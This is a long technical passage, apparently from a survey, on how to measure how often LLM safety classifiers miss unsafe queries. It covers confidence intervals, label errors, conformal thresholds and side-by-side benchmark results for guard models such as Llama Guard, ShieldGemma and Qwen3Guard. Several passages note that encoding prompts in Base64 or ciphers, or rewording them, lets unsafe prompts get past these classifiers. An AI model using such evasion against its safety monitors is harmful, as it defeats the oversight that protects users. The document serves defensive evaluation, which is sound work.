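A classifier that misses no unsafe queries in a test may still have an FSR above zero. If its true FSR is p, the chance that it catches all of n independent unsafe queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if the classifier misses none of the n queries, we can be 95% confident that its FSR is at most about 3/n. Showing that the FSR is at most 1% takes about 300 unsafe queries if the classifier misses none, about 475 if it misses one, and about 630 if it misses two.

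| Unsafe queries | If the classifier misses none, FSR is at most | If it misses 5%, the 95% interval is |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.1% to 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4.3% to 5.8% |

These numbers apply to each category separately, so showing an FSR of at most 1% in each of ten categories takes about 3,000 unsafe queries. If a report gives 95% intervals for 20 categories, on average one of them will not contain the true rate.

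The formulas assume that queries are independent, so they don't account for the similarity between paraphrases of the same request. A bootstrap can, if it resamples whole requests, each with all of its paraphrases. It draws requests at random with replacement, recalculates the FSR, and repeats this many times to show how much the FSR varies.

#### Comparing two classifiers

When two classifiers label the same queries, comparing their separate intervals can hide a real difference. Suppose that one misses 30 of 300 unsafe queries and the other misses 18. Their intervals overlap, at 7.1% to 13.9% and 3.8% to 9.3%. But suppose that both miss the same 14, so the first alone misses 16 and the second alone misses 4. McNemar's test, which Kabir and colleagues used to compare results across scripts, looks only at the cases where the results differ:

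(|16 − 4| − 1)² ÷ (16 + 4) = 6.05.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

#### Averaging across test sets

An average FSR across test sets can also be misleading, because it depends on how the sets are weighted. If a classifier misses 50 of 1,000 unsafe queries in one test set and 20 of 50 in another, pooling the queries gives an FSR of 6.7%, while averaging the two rates gives 22.5%. Either figure is a reliable estimate of the FSR in use only if its weights match the mix of unsafe queries that the operator receives.

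For each dataset, HiveTrace's leaderboard takes the harmonic mean of 1 − FSR and 1 − FUR, which is closer to the lower of the two values. Like F1, this score doesn't show which error is larger, but HiveTrace also plots the two rates separately. It publishes no intervals or sample sizes, and it warns that small differences in ranking may not be significant.

### Two kinds of miss

A single false safe rate combines misses on harms that the classifier's policy covers with misses on harms it doesn't cover. A developer might fix the first kind with better training or a lower threshold, and the second by adding the harm to the policy.

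*CourtGuard* used ShieldGemma to check for only the four kinds of harm the model covers, but scored it on benchmarks that also included privacy violations and defamation. The 2-billion-parameter version missed 578 of 817 unsafe items, a false safe rate of 71%, but the total doesn't show how many of the missed items belonged to those four categories.

To separate the classifier's errors from differences in policy, labellers can judge every query twice, once under the classifier's policy and once under the tester's. Suppose 400 queries are unsafe under the tester's policy, and 300 of them are also unsafe under the classifier's. If the classifier misses 30 of these 300 and 80 of the other 100, its overall false safe rate (FSR) is 27.5%. The rate is 10% for queries that its own policy counts as unsafe and 80% for the rest.

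*Bielik Guard* used this kind of double labelling to compare classifiers with different policies. Annotators judged each flagged text under each model's policy. Llama Guard 3 8B had a precision of 13.6%, so most of the texts it flagged were safe even under its own policy. The same method would work for misses if annotators also checked texts the classifiers had passed.

If a classifier accepts a written policy, the tester can also rerun the classifier with the tester's own policy in the prompt. Misses that disappear were probably due to a difference between the two policies, and those that remain show that the classifier can't apply the tester's policy reliably. If the classifier has fixed categories, the tester has to report harms outside those categories separately.

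A classifier's false safe rate can depend on whether the test set was labelled under the same policy the classifier was given. In *CourtGuard*, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B had the MLCommons policy in its prompt and missed 34 of 345 unsafe responses (9.9%) in a set that people had labelled under that policy. It missed 258 of 817 (31.6%) on eight other benchmarks with their own definitions of harm. The difference in policy may explain only part of the gap, because the two sets also contain different kinds of content.

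A classifier may be unable to follow a new policy. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested models on policies supplied at run time, at three levels of difficulty. Guard models designed to accept such policies were competitive only at the easiest level. Their performance fell sharply when rules depended on each other or the policy used an unfamiliar framework. A detailed policy may therefore cover more harms but make the classifier less reliable at applying any of its rules.

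### Errors in the labels

Some apparent misses are mistakes in the test set. Suppose that a share e of the items labelled unsafe are really safe. A good classifier will pass nearly all of them, and each will count as a miss. If the classifier treats these items like other safe ones, then

measured FSR = (1 − e) × true FSR + e × (1 − FUR).

If a classifier has a true FSR of 5% and a FUR of 2%, and 10% of the queries labeled unsafe are actually safe, its measured FSR is 14.3%. Even a perfect classifier would have a measured FSR of 10% on this test set. Unsafe queries mislabeled as safe hide misses, because passing them counts as correct.

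In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) inspected some of their guard model's errors on five benchmarks and judged that a substantial share came from debatable labels. The items labelled unsafe included a question about how to "wipe out the competition", a request for Frodo Baggins's driver's licence number, and the fragment "Yes, that is the one", which came from a longer conversation that the model never saw. A request to find a hit man was labelled safe.

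Other misses were real errors, including a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and some harmful requests wrapped in long fictional stories. It is unclear how much of the false safe rate the debatable labels explain, because the paper doesn't count them and its authors were judging their own model.

*CourtGuard* measured the effect of changing labels. Its reviewers looked at cases where their classifier disagreed with a benchmark, and changed a label only if three people all agreed with the classifier. They changed about 14% to 15% of the labels in samples from two benchmarks, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. Across all eight benchmarks, the FSR of the guard model WildGuard fell from 11.8% (96 of 817) to 6.5% (52 of 799). Llama Guard 4's fell less, from 28.8% to 25.0%, so changing labels can also change the gap between classifiers. *CourtGuard* notes that many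 of the original labels reflected a different policy rather than being simply wrong.

Reviewing only the items where the classifier and the benchmark disagree leaves some errors in place, because nobody reviews an unsafe item that both label safe. This kind of review can also favour the classifier whose disagreements determined which items were reviewed.

The same selection makes it hard to estimate how common bad labels are. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checked about 1,000 cybersecurity questions where at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the official one. The official answer was wrong for 23.8% of them. The paper says this figure can't be applied to the full benchmarks, because it covers only the suspicious questions. To estimate the overall error rate, reviewers should also relabel a random sample of all items without seeing the classifier's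 answers.

### Test items the classifier has already seen

A classifier may do well on a public benchmark because its training data included the same or similar items. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) and *GuardNet* (2026) both found that some guard models did far worse on new prompts than on public ones, although new prompts may also be harder.

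The best protection against test queries leaking into training is to write some queries after the classifier's training has finished and keep them private. Developers who train their own classifier should also keep related items together when they split their data. Kabir and colleagues put all translations and variants of a prompt in the same part of the split, so the classifier was never tested on another version of a prompt it had trained on. *Shieldstral* also used different harm categories for testing than for training, so that a model couldn't do well just by memorising the training labels.

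### Auditing live traffic

A test set contains only the queries that someone thought to include, so an operator should also look for misses in real traffic, checking queries the classifier passed as well as those it flagged. In the *Bielik Guard* comparison on 3,000 user prompts, annotators only had the resources to check texts that at least one classifier had flagged. The results gave precision but not recall or the FSR, because nobody knew how many unsafe texts had passed every classifier.

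Suppose that a classifier receives 1,000,000 queries and flags 5,000. Reviewers check all the flagged queries and confirm that 800 are unsafe. They also check a random 5,000 of the 995,000 passed queries and find one that is unsafe. Then

estimated misses = 995,000 × (1 ÷ 5,000) = 199

estimated FSR = 199 ÷ (199 + 800) ≈ 20%.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single query. With one unsafe query found in 5,000, the 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 1,109 misses in the passed traffic, or an FSR of about 0.6% to 58%. If the reviewers had found no unsafe queries, the estimate would be zero, but the FSR could still be as high as about 43%. If they had found two, the estimate would be 33%, so one labelling mistake can change the result considerably.

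Checking more queries narrows the interval but takes a lot of reviewer time. If reviewers checked 50,000 passed queries and found ten unsafe ones, the estimated false safe rate would still be about 20%, with an interval from about 11% to 31%.

#### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Reviewers can use their time better by checking more of the queries that the classifier almost flagged. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this approach, called stratified sampling, for measuring how much harmful content platforms miss under the EU's law on online services. The operator divides the content the classifier passed into bands by score, checks a random sample from each band, and multiplies the share found harmful by the band's size. Adding the results gives an unbiased estimate of the number of harmful items missed, even if the scores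 are poor, because people decide which items are harmful and every item has a known chance of selection.

Suppose the passed traffic contains 199 unsafe queries, as in the estimate above. Of these, 160 are among the 20,000 queries that scored just below the threshold, and 39 are among the other 975,000. With a simple random sample of 5,000 queries, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 199, as large as the number of misses. If reviewers instead check 1,000 queries near the threshold and 4,000 from the rest, the standard error falls to about 113. They would have to check about 15,600 queries in a simple random sample to get the same standard error.

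This doesn't rule out a large number of misses with low scores. The 4,000 checks outside the top band would most likely find no misses, and zero in 4,000 is compatible with about 730 misses among 975,000 queries. An operator worried about harms that the classifier doesn't recognise at all could divide the passed traffic using a second classifier's scores, since the second classifier may give high scores to some of the queries that the first one missed.

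### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A tester can also choose an acceptable FSR first and then find a threshold that achieves it. The usual method is to adjust the threshold until it works well on a validation set, but *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that this gives no guarantee about new data. Conformal prediction does give one, as long as the new data resembles the old.

To keep the expected FSR at or below 5%, the operator can have the classifier score 99 unsafe queries not used in training, with higher scores meaning more likely unsafe. The classifier then passes a new query only if its score is below the fifth lowest of those 99 scores, and flags everything else.

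If a new unsafe query comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. The query gets through only if it ranks among the lowest five, so the chance of that is at most 5%. In general, with n examples and a target of ε, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down. A 5% target requires at least 19 examples, and a 1% target requires at least 99. The guarantee holds however good or bad the classifier is.

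Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that the conformal method gives a different kind of guarantee from the earlier test, in which even 300 unsafe queries without a miss were only just enough to show an FSR of at most 1%. The conformal guarantee applies to the average FSR over all the sets of examples that an operator might have drawn, so one particular set can give a threshold that is too high. With 99 examples and the fifth-lowest score, the true FSR will usually be between about 2% and 9%, and about one set in 20 will give an FSR above 9%. An operator that wants 95% confidence that its own FSR is at most 5% should use the second-lowest score instead.

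Neither version limits false alarms. If many safe queries score above the threshold, the classifier will flag them all. Luo and colleagues tested the method on warning systems for drivers and for robots that grasp objects, and many setups had a FUR below 1%. When they used less informative scores, false alarms increased but the FSR did not. *ConformalGuard* applies the same idea to safe examples, so it limits the FUR but does not guarantee a limit on the FSR. An operator who sets the threshold to limit one rate therefore has to measure the other and decide whether it is acceptable.

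The guarantee also applies to unsafe queries as a whole, so the FSR for one kind of harm could be much higher than an overall FSR of 5%. Setting a separate threshold for each category avoids this, but each category needs its own set of examples, and the operator needs to know which threshold applies to a new query.

The assumption that new queries resemble old ones is weakest when people are trying to get past the classifier. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a classifier trained on ordinary prompts sorted 79% of them correctly into one safe and 13 harm categories, but only 59% of prompts reworded to evade safeguards. A threshold based on ordinary prompts could therefore let through far more than 5% of the reworded ones. The operator should regularly add newly discovered attacks to its examples and recalculate the threshold, although attackers may change their wording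 again before the next update.

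## Side-by-side tests on general harm benchmarks

An operator that hasn't yet tested a classifier on its own queries can look at published comparisons. These run many classifiers on the same public datasets, so no classifier scores better just because its items were easier. The FSRs in these comparisons range from about 4% to 84%, and Llama Guard 4's alone range from 6.5% to 78%. Much of the variation comes from what each test counts as unsafe.

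### Fourteen guard models on 79,331 items

Harsh and colleagues report some of the highest rates. They ran 14 open guard models on 43,393 unsafe and 35,938 safe items from four datasets. Qwen Guard, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, missed 16% of the unsafe items. Llama Guard 4 missed 67%, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B missed 75%, and MetaHateBERT, a small hate-speech detector, missed 84%. The FSR also depends heavily on the kind of harm:

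| Model | All unsafe items | Violence | Self-harm | Hate speech | Harassment | Profanity | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 16% | 2% | 2% | 10% | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| WildGuard | 26% | 3% | 4% | 19% | 30% | 44% | 42% |
| EthicalEye | 40% | 81% | 58% | 52% | 11% | 8% | 56% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 55% | 30% | 4% | 35% | 84% | 86% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67% | 19% | 19% | 67% | 81% | 88% | 80% |
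| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 75% | 64% | 39% | 66% | 77% | 91% | 89% |
| MetaHateBERT | 84% | 96% | 95% | 80% | 71% | 79% | 92% |

Harsh and colleagues calculate that Llama Guard 4 missed 19% of harms in explicit categories and 83% in implicit ones, and they suggest that it relies on keywords instead of meaning. These figures match its average miss rates for violence and self-harm (19%) and for harassment, profanity and threats (83%). But profanity is explicit, so reliance on keywords doesn't explain well why Llama Guard 4 missed 88% of it. A simpler explanation is that Llama Guard's list of hazards has no category for profanity. EthicalEye, a small toxicity detector, has the opposite pattern, missing 8% of profanity and 81% of violence.

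Most of the unsafe items are offensive text rather than requests for help with something harmful. About 73% come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments from the web, and Llama Guard 4 missed 78% of these. It missed 7% to 8% of the forbidden requests in HarmBench and StrongREJECT, but these two datasets contribute only 257 items, too few to affect the overall rate much. Qwen Guard's worst result, missing 70 of the 154 StrongREJECT requests, also has little effect on its overall rate. The next four models in the ranking caught all of these requests.

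Ranking by recall also favors models that flag many items, whether safe or unsafe. PoliteGuard, which classifies text by how polite it is, ranked ninth, ahead of ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 4 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard. It caught 59% of the unsafe items but flagged more than half of the safe ones, so it did little better than guessing. Qwen Guard ranked first by recall but fifth by accuracy because it flagged about 46% of the safe items. For the other 13 models, the published precision figures and confusion matrices imply different FURs (11% or 27% for Llama Guard 4, for example), so their false alarms are harder to judge.

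All the safe items come from RealToxicityPrompts, and no person labelled them. Perspective API, an automatic tool, scored each text for several kinds of toxicity, and Harsh and colleagues counted a text as unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. By their counts, 79% of the "safe" items scored between 0.3 and 0.5, close to the threshold. The published figures imply that Qwen Guard flagged about half of these borderline items and about a quarter of the lower-scoring ones, so its FUR on ordinary requests could be much lower than 46%.

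Each score is also an average over the prompt and the text that followed it in the original source. Harsh and colleagues tested the guard models on the prompts only, so some labels may depend on text the models did not receive.

Moving the cut-off changes the FSR even though every model's answers stay the same. Qwen Guard's FSR is 29% if everything above 0.3 counts as unsafe, and 8% if only items above 0.7 do. It has the lowest FSR of the 14 models in both cases, but only if its "controversial" verdicts count as unsafe.

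### The "controversial" label

When "controversial" counts as safe instead of unsafe, Qwen Guard's recall falls from 84% to 47%, and its rank drops from first to tenth. Ovalle and colleagues tested a larger version of the model both ways and got similar results on requests. The table gives error rates calculated from the two papers' published figures. The last column shows the λ above which counting "controversial" as unsafe is the better choice, assuming 1% of queries are unsafe.

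| Test | "Controversial" counts as unsafe | "Controversial" counts as safe | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh and colleagues, prompts | FSR 16%, FUR 46% | FSR 53%, FUR 7% | 104 |
| Ovalle and colleagues, requests | FSR 14%, FUR 29% | FSR 50%, FUR 6% | 64 |
| Ovalle and colleagues, responses | FSR 29%, FUR 6% | FSR 50%, FUR 2% | 23 |

Harsh and colleagues argue that catching 37 percentage points more harmful content outweighs the extra false alarms. That is probably true on their test set, where more than half the items are unsafe. On traffic where 1% of queries are unsafe, it is true only if a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Their argument is stronger for responses, because the stricter reading adds far fewer false alarms there.

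Some comparisons score the model twice, counting "controversial" as unsafe and then as safe, and keep the better result on each benchmark. *Exstill* (2026), which compares the Polyglot-DC guard models with four public ones, uses this "best mode", as Qwen3Guard's developers did for their own results. An operator can't do the same, because it has to pick a setting before knowing which suits the next query. The better setting also varies between tests. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen Guard's F1 was 76% with "controversial" counted as unsafe and 61% with it counted as safe. On a multilingual test in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 78.9 with the stricter setting and 87.1 with the looser one.

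Even classifiers with similar best-mode scores can have very different false alarm rates. In *Exstill*, Polyglot-DC2-Guard came within one F1 point of Qwen3Guard-4B on each of four combined scores, but it flagged 9.8% of a set of harmless items, less than half of Qwen3Guard-4B's rate.

### General-purpose LLMs and guard models on the same items

Harsh and colleagues tested only dedicated classifiers. Hu's Safety-Flag tests general-purpose LLMs and guard models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks, split roughly evenly between harmful and harmless. The benchmarks range from jailbreak-style prompts to prejudiced statements without slurs and everyday moral judgements. For each item, the general-purpose models choose either "flag" or "do not flag".

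| Model | Type | FUR | FSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General-purpose LLM | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | General-purpose LLM | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General-purpose LLM | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General-purpose LLM | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General-purpose LLM | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General-purpose LLM | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | General-purpose LLM | 9.7% | 19.4% |
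| gpt-4.1-mini | General-purpose LLM | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard model | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard model | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard model | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard model | 3.8% | 50.2% |

The guard models' averages leave out the moral judgements, which fall outside their policies.

The general-purpose models err in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. The newest model, gpt-5.4-mini, missed 19% of the harmful items, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 22%. When Hu recalculated the results without any one benchmark, each ranked model still leaned toward the same type of error as before.

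The results were much less stable when Hu changed the question. In the main test, option A meant "flag" and option B meant "do not flag". Hu swapped the letters and retested four models on three of the benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B's average FUR fell from 88% to 37%, so part of its apparent strictness was a tendency to answer A. On the moral judgements, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of the immoral actions before the swap and 2% after it, while its FUR rose from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instruction without swapping the letters usually left the direction of error the same. However, it still cut Llama-3.1-8B's FUR from 97% to 49% on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that look dangerous and their unsafe counterparts.

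These sensitivities make it hard to treat any one number as a property of the model. They matter most for small models that choose between lettered options, and Hu didn't repeat the check on gpt-5.4-mini.

Hu concludes that dedicated guard models raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose LLMs. All four guard models had a lower FUR than the six open LLMs' average of 33% on the benchmarks used for both groups. But without Llama-3.1-8B, that average falls to about 23%. Two of the remaining five LLMs also have a lower FUR than the guard model Aegis, so the choice of model matters more than whether it is a guard model.

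Some of the guard models' misses come from narrow policies. ShieldGemma, which checks for only four kinds of harm, missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which covers 14. Llama Guard 3 covers more kinds of harm, but its 34.5% miss rate could also include items outside its policy. WildGuard had the lowest miss rate of the four models, although its training data overlapped with one of the benchmarks.

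Policy can't explain all the misses by general-purpose models, because these models had no fixed list of harms. OLMo-2-7B missed 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails but only 16% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which are mostly blunt. The other five open LLMs missed none of the unsafe XSTest prompts. On ToxiGen, which tests for implicit prejudice, OLMo-2-7B missed 72% of the harmful statements, Qwen2.5-7B missed 28%, and the other four missed 5% or less.

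### Prompts, reasoning and final answers

*TRACE*, by Wu and colleagues, scores prompts, reasoning and final answers separately, whereas Harsh and colleagues tested only prompts and Safety-Flag mixes prompts with other kinds of text. Its examples come from four models' responses to 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. Two of the models had their refusals disabled, so the set includes answers that give real help as well as refusals. Removing incomplete responses left 5,000 examples, each with a prompt, reasoning and an answer.

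The 18 guard models averaged an F1 of 76% on prompts, 71% on answers and 66% on reasoning. The best models did much better than average. PolyGuard-8B had an FSR of 9.6% and a FUR of 9.1% on prompts. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had an FSR of 10.6% on answers and 13.7% on reasoning, with a FUR of about 15% on both.

Even PolyGuard-8B did badly when attackers encoded the prompt, for example with Base64 or a simple letter-substitution cipher. Its F1 on prompts fell from 91% to under 5%. WildGuard's fell from 86% to zero, which means it didn't catch any of these unsafe prompts. An average over all ten kinds of attack would hide this weakness from an operator whose users know how to encode text.

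*TRACE* and Safety-Flag report opposite error patterns for ShieldGemma. In *TRACE*, its FUR was much higher than its FSR, while in Safety-Flag it flagged only 3.8% of the harmless items and missed half of the harmful ones. It also missed more than half of the unsafe items in the test by Harsh and colleagues. The results may differ because the teams gave it different guidelines or converted its output into a verdict differently. ShieldGemma must have missed unsafe prompts in *TRACE* too, because the larger version's F1 was only 60%, and a classifier that flagged every prompt would have scored about 70%.

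*TRACE* took most of its labels from a majority vote of three LLMs. People intervened only when no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its verdict. Any systematic error that two of the models shared would therefore carry over into the labels.

### Tests of newer models

The six open LLMs in Safety-Flag date from 2023 and 2024, so their miss rates are weak evidence about later models. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best systems caught 93% to 96% of harmful content, for an FSR of 4% to 7%. The best guard models and the best general-purpose LLMs did not differ significantly, although guard models were typically about five times as fast.

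These low rates are for clear-cut cases, since Waibl and colleagues left out borderline prompts and two team members had to approve every prompt in the set. The set has 100 prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm, which is enough to compare systems overall but too few to show a very low FSR for any one kind. General-purpose LLMs had a higher median detection rate than guard models on three of four datasets of jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests.

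Ovalle and colleagues used a harder set that deliberately includes grey-area requests, some harmful and some harmless. They tested three recent general-purpose LLMs and several guard models. They gave their own harm policy to every model in the table except Iris Content Guard, which had learned it in training. The default FSRs below are calculated from the published F1 scores and false alarms on requests.

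| Model | Type | FUR by default | FSR by default | FSR with FUR capped at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Guard model | 12% | 9% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | General-purpose LLM | 11% | 12% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General-purpose LLM | 9% | 13% | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General-purpose LLM | 8% | 18% | 34% |
| Shieldstral | Guard model | 17% | 30% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Guard model | 5% | 35% | 34% |
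| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | Guard model | 5% | 37% | 38% |

By default, the three general-purpose LLMs missed 12% to 18% of harmful requests, compared with 30% to 37% for the guard models that read the policy from a prompt. The LLMs missed only 6% to 10% of harmful responses. Iris Content Guard did best on requests, but its developer, Reflection, also built the test and wrote the policy. The comparison between the other models is less likely to be biased, but it covers only open models, so it doesn't show how well the strongest closed ones would do.

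The general-purpose LLMs lose most of this advantage when the operator caps the FUR at 5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's FSR stays at 13% with a 10% cap but rises to 53% with a 5% cap. The LLMs reason before they answer and then give nearly all their verdicts with a probability close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold removes many correct catches along with the false alarms. At the 5% cap, the best model other than Iris Content Guard missed 38% of the 130 harmful requests about biological weapons.

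Size alone is a poor guide to which of these models will miss the fewest unsafe requests. Harsh and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and recall, but they compared only 14 models, from different developers, and could have missed a real one. Within several families in *TRACE*, the larger version had the higher F1. For GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the 120-billion-parameter version missed slightly more unsafe requests than the 20-billion one.

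### Why one classifier gets such different rates

Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, used Llama Guard 4 as a baseline for their own safety method. Their results and those of Harsh and colleagues show how much the FSR of one model depends on the dataset:

| Dataset | Tested by | Llama Guard 4's FSR |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Aliev and colleagues | 6.5% |
| HEx-PHI | Aliev and colleagues | 6.7% |
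| StrongREJECT | Harsh and colleagues | 7.1% |
| HarmBench | Harsh and colleagues | 7.8% |
| BeaverTails | Harsh and colleagues | 36.9% |
| BeaverTails | Aliev and colleagues | 53.6% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Harsh and colleagues | 78.0% |

The first four datasets consist mainly of direct requests for harmful help, and Llama Guard 4 missed 8% or less of each. The two results for BeaverTails differ partly because Harsh and colleagues removed several categories, including terrorism, financial crime and privacy violations. BeaverTails also labels each prompt together with its response, so some of its "unsafe" prompts may be harmless on their own.

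Differences in policy can explain a large share of apparent misses. Ovalle and colleagues had two LLMs check four public sets of requests against Reflection's policy. Both LLMs disagreed with the original label on 16% of all requests, but on 31% of those labelled harmful. If the LLMs were right, a classifier that followed the policy perfectly would have an FSR of about 31% on the original labels.

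The effect was largest on HarmBench, where the LLMs rejected 100 of the 239 labels. Removing those items lowered Qwen3.8-27B's FSR from about 42% to about 3%. HarmBench includes requests for misinformation, for example, which Reflection's policy has no category for. But filtering can also remove real misses. If both LLMs missed a harm that Qwen3.8-27B had also missed, the item was removed and the miss wasn't counted.

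Whether a classifier's FSR is higher than its FUR varies less between tests than the FSR itself. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B missed 75% of unsafe items in the test by Harsh and colleagues, 35% of harmful requests in the test by Ovalle and colleagues, and only 10% of unsafe responses in *CourtGuard* when the labels followed the policy in its prompt. Its FSR was higher than its FUR in the first two of these tests and in *TRACE*, so an operator has some reason to expect more misses than false alarms from it. Llama Guard 4 also had a higher FSR than FUR in *TRACE* and in the test by Harsh and colleagues, but which of the two rates was higher for ShieldGemma changed between tests.

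Rankings can also change between tests. Harsh and colleagues ranked GPT-OSS-Safeguard below ShieldGemma, but in *TRACE* it had an F1 of 87% on prompts, and the two versions of ShieldGemma had 49% and 60%. Ranking classifiers on identical items is fair for those items and that setup, but an operator with a different policy may get a different order.

An operator can't infer its own FSR from a pooled average either, because the average depends on the mix of unsafe items. If most unsafe queries to a service are direct requests for help with violence, Llama Guard 4's FSR there may be closer to 7% than to the overall 67%. Artificial Analysis weights its three datasets equally, but real traffic is unlikely to split evenly among them.

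The FUR has the same problem. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiChat and 28% of those in XSTest, which people wrote to provoke false alarms. A service would see the higher rate only if many of its users asked innocent questions that sounded dangerous.

The general benchmarks contain few items from specialist fields. Harsh and colleagues removed financial crime from their data, and only 591 of their 79,331 items concern health. Llama Guard 4 missed 43% of the unsafe health items, and Qwen Guard missed 18%. The health items cover misinformation, so these rates don't show how often either model would miss a clinically worded request for a dangerous dose.

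## Tests aimed at one kind of harm or user

Researchers have also built tests for a single field, language or group of users. The FSRs in these tests range from under 1% to over 99%. Many of the highest are for harms that the classifier's policy may not cover, or for languages other than English.

### Medicine

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* tests classifiers on 1,100 harmful medical queries, split evenly among ten kinds of harm, including poisoning, deliberate overdose and suicide. LLMs drafted the queries, and people with a medical background removed the weak ones and rewrote the rest. The safe items are 1,000 questions from US medical licensing exams.

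Llama Guard 3 1B, the smallest model in its family, blocked 98.6% of the harmful queries, for an FSR of 1.4%. ShieldGemma 2B's reported block rate was 98.5%, but its reported number of blocked queries works out to 94.9%, so its FSR was either 1.5% or 5.1%. OpenAI's moderation endpoint blocked only 46%, for an FSR of 54%.

The false alarm rates conflict too. An appendix gives FURs of 6.4% for Llama Guard and 1.3% for ShieldGemma, while the main results give 7.4% and 5.3%, so ShieldGemma may raise far fewer false alarms than Llama Guard or only slightly fewer. The moderation endpoint's FUR is 0.2% or less in both sets of results.

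ShieldGemma's low FSR is surprising, because it missed about half of the unsafe items in the general benchmarks. The mix of harms probably explains much of the difference. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, ShieldGemma 2B missed about 85% of harassment and profanity but only 4% of self-harm. The medical query set has no profanity category, and nearly all of its queries concern serious physical harm, which fits ShieldGemma's category for dangerous content. The paper rates 82% of the queries as high or critical risk. The mix of harms can't be the full explanation, though, because ShieldGemma also missed 30% of the violent items in the earlier test.

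The FURs are weaker evidence than the FSRs because most exam questions are easy to tell apart from a request for help with a poisoning. The false alarms shown in the paper include questions about sedation in intensive care and symptom relief for dying patients, which are harder to distinguish from unsafe requests. A hospital whose staff often ask such questions could have a much higher FUR.

If 1% of queries were unsafe, Llama Guard would have a lower expected cost than the moderation endpoint once λ passed about 12 to 14, based on the published figures. Many operators would put λ well above that for queries about lethal doses, but they would still need to measure the FUR on real clinical questions first.

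The paper also shows how much each filter adds to the main model's own refusals. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 20.7% of the harmful queries without a filter and 18.5% with the moderation endpoint in front of it. The endpoint therefore stopped only about 11% of the queries this model answered unsafely, even though it blocked 46% of all harmful queries. This fits Karne's finding that filters mostly catch what the main model already refuses.

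The overlap was smaller for a model that refused less. OpenBioLLM-8B, a model adapted for medicine, gave unsafe answers to 61.8% of the queries without a filter, and the endpoint stopped about 45% of those. Llama Guard cut the share of unsafe answers to 0.1% for both models.

### Biology

ShieldGemma missed most of the unsafe prompts in a test on protein design. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used 631 prompts asking for toxic protein designs and 300 harmless prompts about proteins. The study measured the share of toxin prompts that either the filter or the main model refused. One of the main models, Llama-3.1-8B, refused only 0.2% by itself, so the results with that model show almost exactly what each filter caught.

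With that model, Llama Guard 3 8B had an FSR of about 16% and a FUR of 11.3%. ShieldGemma 9B had an FSR of about 75% and a FUR of 9.3%. BioSafe-Guard, a domain guard model that Quan and colleagues trained for this task, had an FSR of 1.1% and a FUR of 1.0%.

ShieldGemma missed a much larger share of unsafe prompts in protein design than in medicine. The protein-design test used a larger version of the model, but size is unlikely to explain the gap. A more plausible reason is that a query about an overdose states the harm in everyday words, while a protein-design prompt may state it only in technical ones. If so, ShieldGemma's policy covers the harm but the model often fails to recognise it. Neither paper tests this explanation.

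Some of the domain guard's advantage comes from how Quan and colleagues built the test. They trained BioSafe-Guard on 300 toxin prompts and 300 harmless ones from the same protein database as the test prompts. No prompt appears in both sets, but the test mainly uses one English template, so the training and test prompts may look much alike. On reworded prompts, BioSafe-Guard's FSR rose to 8%, which is still lower than Llama Guard's FSR on the original wording.

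The measured FUR also depends on the choice of safe items here. Quan and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same data, starting from a general language model instead of one trained on biomedical papers. This classifier had a FUR of only 0.7% on the 300 harmless protein prompts. But when they put it in front of Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy on a set of biology exam questions fell from 94.0% to 55.5%, so it must have blocked at least 38% of the questions. With BioSafe-Guard, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

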